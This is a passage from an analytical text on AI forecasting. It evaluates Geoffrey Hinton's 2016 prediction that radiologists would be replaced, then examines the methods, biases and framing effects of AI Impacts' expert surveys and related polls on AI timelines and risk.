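Unlike Dreyfus, who misjudged programs he had never built, Geoffrey Hinton knew his own programs very well but misjudged the work of radiologists. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built the network that made deep learning the standard method for recognising images, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. On 27 October 2016, he spoke on a panel at Toronto's Rotman School of Management, at a conference run by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it could get much more experience. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

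Most people who quote the remark leave out a hedge. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a fuller wording from memory, in which Hinton added that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) records that he repeated the hedge to a journalist.

The remark combines three claims:

- accuracy: deep learning will read medical images better than radiologists do
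- date: it will do so by October 2021, or perhaps October 2026
- need: hospitals will have so little use for new radiologists that they should stop training them

Hinton was an authority on what software can do, including how accurate it could become and when. But the need for radiologists also depends on medicine, law and economics. Gans likewise separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and thinks only the prediction was within Hinton's expertise.

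When scoring the forecast, it is easy to confuse the accuracy of the software with the need for radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, marks the forecast "Missed". It records a claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists, but tests whether the demand for radiologists or their number had fallen by about 2021. The verdict therefore covers the need for radiologists but not the accuracy of the software.

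### How well the software reads scans

Hinton was right on narrow tests well before his deadline. In 2017, a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks (standardised tests) for hundreds of diseases.

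Results from hospitals are harder to interpret. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* describes a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software analysed each mammogram first, and if it found nothing suspicious, a single radiologist signed off the result. Screening with the software detected 20 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' work by 44 per cent. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial compared radiologists with and without software, while Hinton's claim was about software on its own.

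Good trial results have also misled people before. Mammography software from the 1990s did well in trials, and by 2010 American clinicians were using it on about three quarters of screening mammograms. Researchers who studied 43 clinics found that the seven that had adopted the software did 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. The software was far more primitive than deep learning, but part of the problem was how doctors responded to it. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many of those who saw prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer.

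Some radiologists now rate AI highly for particular tasks. Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* quotes Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, who says AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist at reading chest and bone X-rays in emergency departments, but not as good as a radiologist who specialises in those X-rays.

AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 1,094 for radiology. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total above 1,600 by September 2026. These counts are weak evidence of accuracy, because the makers of nearly all the devices only had to show that their product was substantially equivalent to an existing one. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared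 AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 devices, which found that only three had been evaluated for patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions.

Hinton's claim about accuracy came true early for many single findings on test images. There is much less evidence that software working alone can read the whole range of scans better than radiologists. If Hinton meant that, his five-year forecast was wrong, and his ten-year one probably was too.

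### Numbers, vacancies and pay

The profession grew after 2016. AI Forecast Ledger cites 30,723 American radiologists in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17.3 per cent. An economist told Fortune in 2026 that the profession had grown by about 10 per cent over the previous ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

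The number of radiologists is a poor test on its own, because it is limited by the number of training posts. If hospitals needed fewer radiologists, vacancies and pay should fall first. Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at a record high in 2025 and that training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts. Average income was $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by roughly 36 per cent over the same period, so most of that increase was inflation, but pay did not fall in real terms.

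The ten-year deadline in one version of Hinton's forecast passed in October 2026. A month later, Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones wrote in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026) that radiologists were still in demand. Their headline figure, a shortfall of 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, counts the technologists who carry out the scans, so it isn't evidence about Hinton's claim.

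The forecast may have discouraged medical students from becoming radiologists. Wachter says that by 2020 graduates of American medical schools filled only 41 per cent of radiology training posts, because students thought the career too risky. The number of students choosing radiology had nearly doubled by 2024. Graduates of foreign schools could take the other posts, so it is unclear how much the scare reduced the number of new radiologists.

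### Why better reading did not remove the job

Suppose that software does read a scan more accurately than a radiologist. It follows that hospitals need fewer radiologists only if some other things are true as well:

1. The software can read whatever a radiologist reads, in any hospital.
2. Regulators and insurers allow it to work alone.
3. Reading scans is most of the job.
4. The number of scans does not grow enough to use up the time saved.

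Most of the tools on the market look for one finding in one type of image. Wachter describes a radiologist who watched a demonstration in which fracture software found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone it hadn't been trained on. Running many such tools together increases the number of false alarms. If 50 tools each give a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy scans, and their errors are independent, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of healthy scans will pass all of them. A radiologist would have to check false alarms on the other 92 per cent. Real tools vary and their errors overlap, but Palazón complains that AI makes more work than it saves, for example by flagging nipples on chest X-rays as possible tumours.

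Accuracy also falls when a tool is used at a new hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points according to Mousa. Hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already find easiest. Of the models whose makers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38 per cent had been tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

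American regulators distinguish software that assists a doctor, who must still read the scan and sign the report, from software that works alone. Assistive software has to perform as well as products already on sale, while the maker of autonomous software has to prove that the software will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous products, looks for diabetic eye disease. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease, and if the photographs are poor, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist.

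Insurers are wary too. Diagnostic errors make up about a third of American malpractice payouts, and one faulty program could injure many patients before anyone noticed. Insurance contracts now often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, which makes it hard for a hospital to let software sign reports on its own.

People disagree about how much these rules matter. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and argues that he is wrong. Neither is neutral, since Katz's hospitals pay radiologists and AuntMinnie is a news site for them. Trials of software reading scans without a radiologist, in hospitals that had no part in developing it, would make the question easier to settle.

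A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors and sometimes with patients. If AI halved the reading time and everything else took as long as before, each scan would take 82 per cent as much of a radiologist's time, and the same staff could handle about 22 per cent more scans. If AI did all the reading, they could handle about 56 per cent more, and hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56 per cent.

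Demand for imaging has grown that fast before. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, which made radiologists much more productive. At Vancouver General Hospital, their productivity on CT scans rose by 98 per cent within a year. But the amount of imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. Mousa says that no radiologists lost their jobs. Economists call demand elastic when it responds this strongly to a fall in price or waiting time.

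The 36 per cent figure doesn't describe every radiologist. A reader who commented on Mousa's article pointed out that many now work from home and do almost nothing except read images. If a radiologist spends 90 per cent of her time reading, automating all of it would leave a tenth of her work, and the number of scans would have to grow tenfold to keep her fully occupied.

### Hinton's correction

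In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His clarification helps defend the forecast's accuracy but not his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals train them for the whole job.

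Hinton was franker in the June podcast interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called his forecast a bad prediction. He had not expected that making scans cheaper to read would lead to more scans, and he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted of interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he said he didn't know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

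In the same interview he predicted that AI would replace everybody who answers calls about bills, because demand for such calls is not very elastic. The interviewer replied that when companies give AI the simple queries, their staff can spend longer on the difficult ones. Hinton now takes demand into account, which he failed to do in 2016, but he is again making a confident forecast about an occupation outside his own field.

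### Do builders expect change too soon?

Hinton's forecast only partly supports the usual lesson that people who build AI overestimate the speed of change. He overestimated how fast hospitals would change, but not how soon deep learning could do well on test images, since CheXNet came only about a year later. In Collins and Evans's terms, he had contributory expertise in neural networks but, by his own account, little expertise in radiology, even of the interactional kind.

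Others who looked at the job made better forecasts. A month after Hinton's panel, Keith Dreyer, a radiologist who also specialised in computing, told his profession's annual meeting that AI would augment radiologists and not make them obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors studied what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep at least in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the software when they have information it lacks. Dreyer had an interest in his profession's survival and might have said the same whatever the evidence. But he also worked closely with AI, which suggests that working closely with the technology does not by itself lead to Hinton's error.

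The case supports the modest conclusion that understanding a method does not teach a person about an occupation. It can't show how often builders are wrong. People remember this forecast because it was confident, had a date and failed, and hardly anyone revisits the cautious forecasts of 2016. AI Forecast Ledger has marked four of its five settled predictions as missed, but it collects the most prominent ones. Calculating an error rate would require a full set of builders' forecasts, including those that predicted slower progress than occurred, such as Wilbur Wright's estimate that human flight was fifty years away.

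Hinton may also turn out to have been early. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a talk in which he said he was out by a factor of about three, which would move the five-year date to around 2031. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA in 2026 gave priority status, though not clearance, to at least two products that draft a report on a whole chest X-ray for a radiologist to check. Such products could overcome the one-finding limit. Wachter suspects that over several decades hospitals will come to need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans. Even then, the 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have been bad. An American doctor who ignored it and began the usual five years of training in the summer of 2017 finished in 2022 and has since worked in a profession that is short of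 staff.

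## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts has collected forecasts from a much wider range of AI researchers than the few famous ones. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, and much of what newspapers and campaigners report as the view of AI experts comes from these surveys.

Survey results often change when people repeat them. In November 2026, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* quoted Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with current methods. He gave the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

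### Who gets the invitation

AI Impacts treats people as experts if they have recently published in a leading venue. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 authors, and 352 answered, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 the contact list has covered six venues and about 20,000 people.

The rule keeps the surveyors from picking people whose opinions they like. But it selects for skill at AI research, which is different from skill at forecasting. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

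The fourth round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies (10 per cent). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 of the replies. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since AI Impacts' 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

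Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. Others forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. These are the years by which the respondents as a group gave each event a 50 per cent chance:

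| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, with most of the drop after 2022. Grace and colleagues gave the 2022 forecast date for HLMI as 2060, while the newer report gives it as 2059.

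### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives only three points on a curve of probability over time. Half of them receive three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half receive three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each.

They then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's points. Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that person i's curve gives to the event having happened by year t. The group's curve is the plain average

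F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent. So 2047 was not the date a typical respondent gave. It was the year in which the average of everybody's probabilities reached one half.

The choice of average matters when opinion is lopsided. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 85 per cent. The mean is 20 per cent, although four of the five gave 10 or less, and the median is 5. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that most people gave full automation very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a few gave it high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so the average describes a view that few people held.

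Averaging the years instead would be worse, because some respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50 per cent chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

The gamma curve causes a smaller problem. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third. One respondent gave an event a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it more than 99.9 per cent, or odds of about seven thousand to one instead of nine to one. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points, and the group result hardly changed.

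He also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and took medians instead of means. This changed the 50 per cent date to 2073, with the 20 per cent date at 2048 and the 80 per cent date at 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, but is much surer that a summary should show how far people disagree, which a headline like "experts expect it in 2047" barely does. The middle half of respondents gave chances for 2048 ranging from 1 to 60 per cent.

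### Tasks and occupations

In the latest survey, researchers' forecast for full automation of labour was 56 years later than their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of the two questions, so no individual needs to have contradicted themselves. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold much the same views, so the gap between their answers must come from the questions.

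Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before reaching the question about full automation, respondents also forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated.

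The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. In 2023, among people asked to give probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for full automation. For disruption alone to explain this gap, researchers would have to put the chance of a major interruption to science within 20 years above 90 per cent, and it is hard to believe that they do.

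The earlier questions about particular jobs seem a better explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the last job a machine could take has a hard case in mind, while "every task" is abstract and easy to pass over. People may also think of a job as including responsibility and trust, even though the instructions tell them to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself. AI Impacts could test the effect of the earlier questions by asking about full automation without them.

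The survey's dates for HLMI and full automation differ, so quoting only one gives a misleading idea of what the researchers think. Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date.

### A year or a probability

Answers to the HLMI question also depended on how it was asked. In 2023, respondents asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given time gave median answers of 30 per cent within 20 years and 50 per cent within 40. After curve fitting, the estimates for a 50 per cent chance were 17 and 34 years respectively.

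The form of the question moved the predicted date by 17 years, more than the much-discussed 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That drop is still real, because the surveyors used both forms in both years. They tested the answers from people who had to name a year and found a drop too large to put down to chance.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If someone had worked in an area for ten years and thought it had covered a third of the distance, it would need another twenty years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the same survey's estimate of 24 years for HLMI and far below its estimate of 93 years for full automation.

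There is a little evidence about whether individuals keep to their forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022) resurveyed in 2019 people who had answered in 2016. Their group forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the panel was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Newly invited researchers gave 2060.

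In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found another inconsistency in the 2023 answers. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI. Mowshowitz says this makes no sense, because a machine built so differently from a person could hardly beat people at everything by only a little. "Better" doesn't strictly imply "vastly better", but a machine only slightly ahead of people at its worst task would probably be far ahead at most others.

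All this suggests that most respondents don't hold a stable forecast. They seem to work one out when asked, and the question's wording affects what comes to mind. By contrast, an engineer predicting the loss of next month's training run would use the same curve whether asked for the loss at a given budget or the budget needed to reach a given loss.

The forecast dates themselves therefore deserve little trust. Changes between surveys are more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same, and a bias that affects each survey similarly would not hide a change. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers clearly came to expect HLMI sooner. That shift is evidence of how recent progress looked to people in the field, even if 2042 is a poor estimate.

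### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, and they expected 20 of them within ten years. That period ended in 2026. The table shows some of the milestones, with the year by which respondents gave each a 50 per cent chance:

| Milestone | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | about 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
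| Fold laundry as fast and as well as a shop employee | about 2022 | A leading robot of 2022 folded only 30 to 40 garments an hour |
| Beat the best StarCraft players, seeing only the screen | about 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
| Write simple Python programs | about 2024 | Codex did so in 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | about 2025 | Agent57 passed a human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 |
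| Write a good high-school history essay | about 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam with essays in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in 2025, when the best human score on the same paper was 90 |

In 2023 the forecaster Patrick Levermore scored the survey's milestone forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. By his count, the respondents had expected nine milestones to happen by then, and ten had. That total could be right even if the individual forecasts were wrong. Levermore also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers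 scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had made every predicted wait 1.5 times as long, or shortened every wait by the same factor.

In 2023 the researchers showed no strong general bias towards early or late dates, and their errors depended on the task. Laundry-folding robots came later than they forecast, while programs that write code and essays came earlier. The Putnam forecast was wrong by about 25 years. They expected research mathematics to take around half a century, and that forecast looks similarly wrong. Scoring these forecasts takes judgement, because there is no agreed test for when a milestone like "a good essay" has been reached.

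Later respondents don't seem to have learned from this. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 of the tasks across the rounds and found that 15 had moved later since 2016. One possible reason is that people tend to think a hard task is "about ten years off" whenever they are asked. The surveyors also kept every old task on the list, including any they thought AI could already do.

### Changing the sample

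Before AI Impacts began, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives the median year by which each group saw a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median was 2040 for attendees of conferences on AGI, 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI authors. The median for all respondents was 2040.

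The headline figure largely reflected the AGI group's answers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, explains that 72 of the 170 respondents came from the AGI conference and only 29 from the most cited authors. The AGI group also had the highest response rate.

Sending the same invitation to every author avoids that mistake, but the average forecast still depends on who works in the field. In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. That difference is larger than the change in the average between 2016 and 2024. Grace and colleagues found that the Asian group also expected HLMI significantly sooner in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

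Surveys may largely miss the researchers who see the newest systems first. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, publish less and less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on, so its surveyors think company staff are probably under-represented. Panels on AI risk have the same problem. Only nine of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) worked at a frontier company. Including more company staff would probably make the predicted dates earlier, but it is less clear that the dates would be more accurate, because these people chose their employer partly for their beliefs about AI and have a financial stake in it.

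Interviewing AI companies' staff directly can produce an unrepresentative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent and another at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed.

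Self-selection can greatly change a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts asks about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers in 2023. The slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but most of the audience had presumably come because the subject already worried them. Self-selection also affects a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety. They have probably thought about the danger more than most researchers, but few people make a career of reducing a risk they consider negligible, so their answers represent the views of that community rather than the whole field.

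### Results that seem to conflict

In the 2024 AI Impacts round, the median respondent put a 10 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18 per cent. But when O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Their 4,260 respondents answered in June and July 2024, less than six months before the AI Impacts round. O'Donovan and colleagues work in the department of science and technology studies at University College London (UCL), and think talk of speculative dangers distracts from harms the public already cares about.

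The two results are compatible because the UCL question allowed only one worry, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of one outcome. A person may give extinction a 10 per cent chance some day and still worry more about fake news this year. When AI Impacts asked about degrees of concern, 83 per cent of its respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers in both surveys worried more about misinformation than about runaway machines.

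The 3 per cent also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, and the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 per cent of answers. Another 4 per cent were classed as "alignment and control" (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control). Some of the people who gave those answers may have had a catastrophe in mind.

One might still expect someone who believed that AI had a one in ten chance of ending human power to mention that danger first. Perhaps many respondents think it is far off, or perhaps they typed 10 per cent without holding a belief they would act on. The wording effects make the second explanation plausible, but the results of neither survey show which is right.

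The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this result against short timelines, although the question covered only one method. AI Impacts asks about a date and allows any method, so a researcher can think that larger versions of today's systems will not produce AGI and still expect new ideas to succeed by 2042.

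A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers do combine such views. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers about AGI. Sixty-six per cent said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52 per cent said it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people must have given both answers, though some may have contradicted themselves.

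It will be hard to tell whether the AAAI respondents were right, because "current approaches" keep changing. If a future system combines a language model with a training method that was new in 2025, people will disagree about whether it scaled up current approaches or added an idea that those approaches lacked.

Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. Its experts were people living in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The UCL team found a similar gap, with 9 per cent of researchers and 28 per cent of the British public saying that the risks outweigh the benefits.

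Many optimistic researchers also take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

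Researchers disagree even when they are asked the same question. In 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought it was low and the evidence very weak. A third group refused to give a number because too little is known, so an average of the percentages would leave them out.

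### Should anyone ask researchers for forecasts?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He told *Scientific American* in January 2024 that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. He also complained that respondents had to assume in some questions that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline.

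AI Impacts has strong ties to people worried about AI risk, so it is natural to suspect its surveys of bias. Katja Grace, who leads the project, answers critics in its *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and each respondent could get 50 dollars. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the final page, so few people can have quit when asked about extinction.

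In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. This is Grace's best evidence that the figure is not due to worried people volunteering. But it also gives a reason to doubt the figure, because people with no idea might type 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but not impossible".

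Grace partly answers that too, noting that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. She adds that someone who meant one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. These points make it unlikely that the median respondent thinks the risk is tiny, but they don't show that anyone has a good way to estimate it.

Refusals like Dietterich's could still bias the result. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined the survey explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this objection is.

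Grace also defends her survey by comparing its 15 per cent response rate in 2023 with the 4 per cent she gives for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues put the UCL rate at 7.6 per cent. Both UCL figures are correct, because the team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6 per cent) started the questionnaire and 4,260 (4 per cent) were included in the analysis. AI Impacts counted everyone who entered any answer, so the fairer comparison is between 15 and at most 7.6 per cent. AI Impacts still had the higher rate in 2023, but its lead had shrunk by the 2024 round, when 10 per cent replied.

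The UCL team's main objection, which would stand even if every researcher had answered, is that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides the variety and uncertainty normal in science. In its own summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), the team values researchers' views for what they reveal about the people steering the technology, not for their predictive power.

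Grace agrees that the predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. But she says that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to hurry or restrain a technology rests on a guess about its effects. She also points out that the surveys refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

The surveys can support that modest claim despite their flaws, because every form of the question has found a substantial number of researchers who don't dismiss the danger. The data are far too imprecise to tell a government whether to retrain its workers by 2042. The UCL objection is right about that use, but its own question, "what most worries you", has limits too, because respondents also name whatever comes to mind first.

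### Laboratories and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI ever faster. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, from professors to doctoral students. The academics were more sceptical that AI would bring explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

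That proportion is weak evidence about the field, and the interviews are more useful for learning how people reason than for estimating how many agree. The interviewers worked within a training programme for AI safety research, and they looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Yet Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. Interviews with seven current employees cannot establish such a broad claim.

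The divide between company researchers and academics seems at first to count against MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who produce a technology have more doubts about it than people one step away. Company researchers build the frontier models, and academics mostly study or use what the companies release, so academics should have been surer of rapid progress, but they were less sure.

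Some of the academics prefer approaches that the companies neglect, so a defender of the certainty trough can place them further out, among the doubtful backers of rival technologies. But the trough will fit any result if the academics' answers determine whether they count as close users or distant rivals.

It also concerns certainty, which is different from high expectations. A professor can be certain that no intelligence explosion will happen. One company researcher in the interviews expected self-improving AI but compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, because he or she couldn't see beyond it. That researcher combines high expectations with great uncertainty, as MacKenzie would predict of a producer.

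Tech Brew (2025) quotes the UCL team as saying that their results fit a related hypothesis, "distance lends enchantment", which means that a technology looks more impressive from further away. But in their data, less than 1 per cent of researchers thought that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the British public, so the people closest to AI were more optimistic about its benefits. The hypothesis may fit views of what AI can do now better, since about 5 per cent of the researchers named hype as their chief worry and a similar share named public misunderstanding.

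AI Impacts may already have the data for a better test. Half its respondents give the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. The gap between the first and last years shows how uncertain each person is, whether their middle date is early or late. If the trough applies to AI, that gap should be wider among people who train frontier models than among those who manage or sell them. But few managers and salespeople publish at NeurIPS, so AI Impacts would have to invite them separately.

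Even a clear difference would not show that working at a company changes anyone's mind, because people's expectations about AGI also affect who joins a company and who leaves. To separate these effects, someone would have to ask researchers the same questions before they move between a university and a company, and again a few years later.

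## Why Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree

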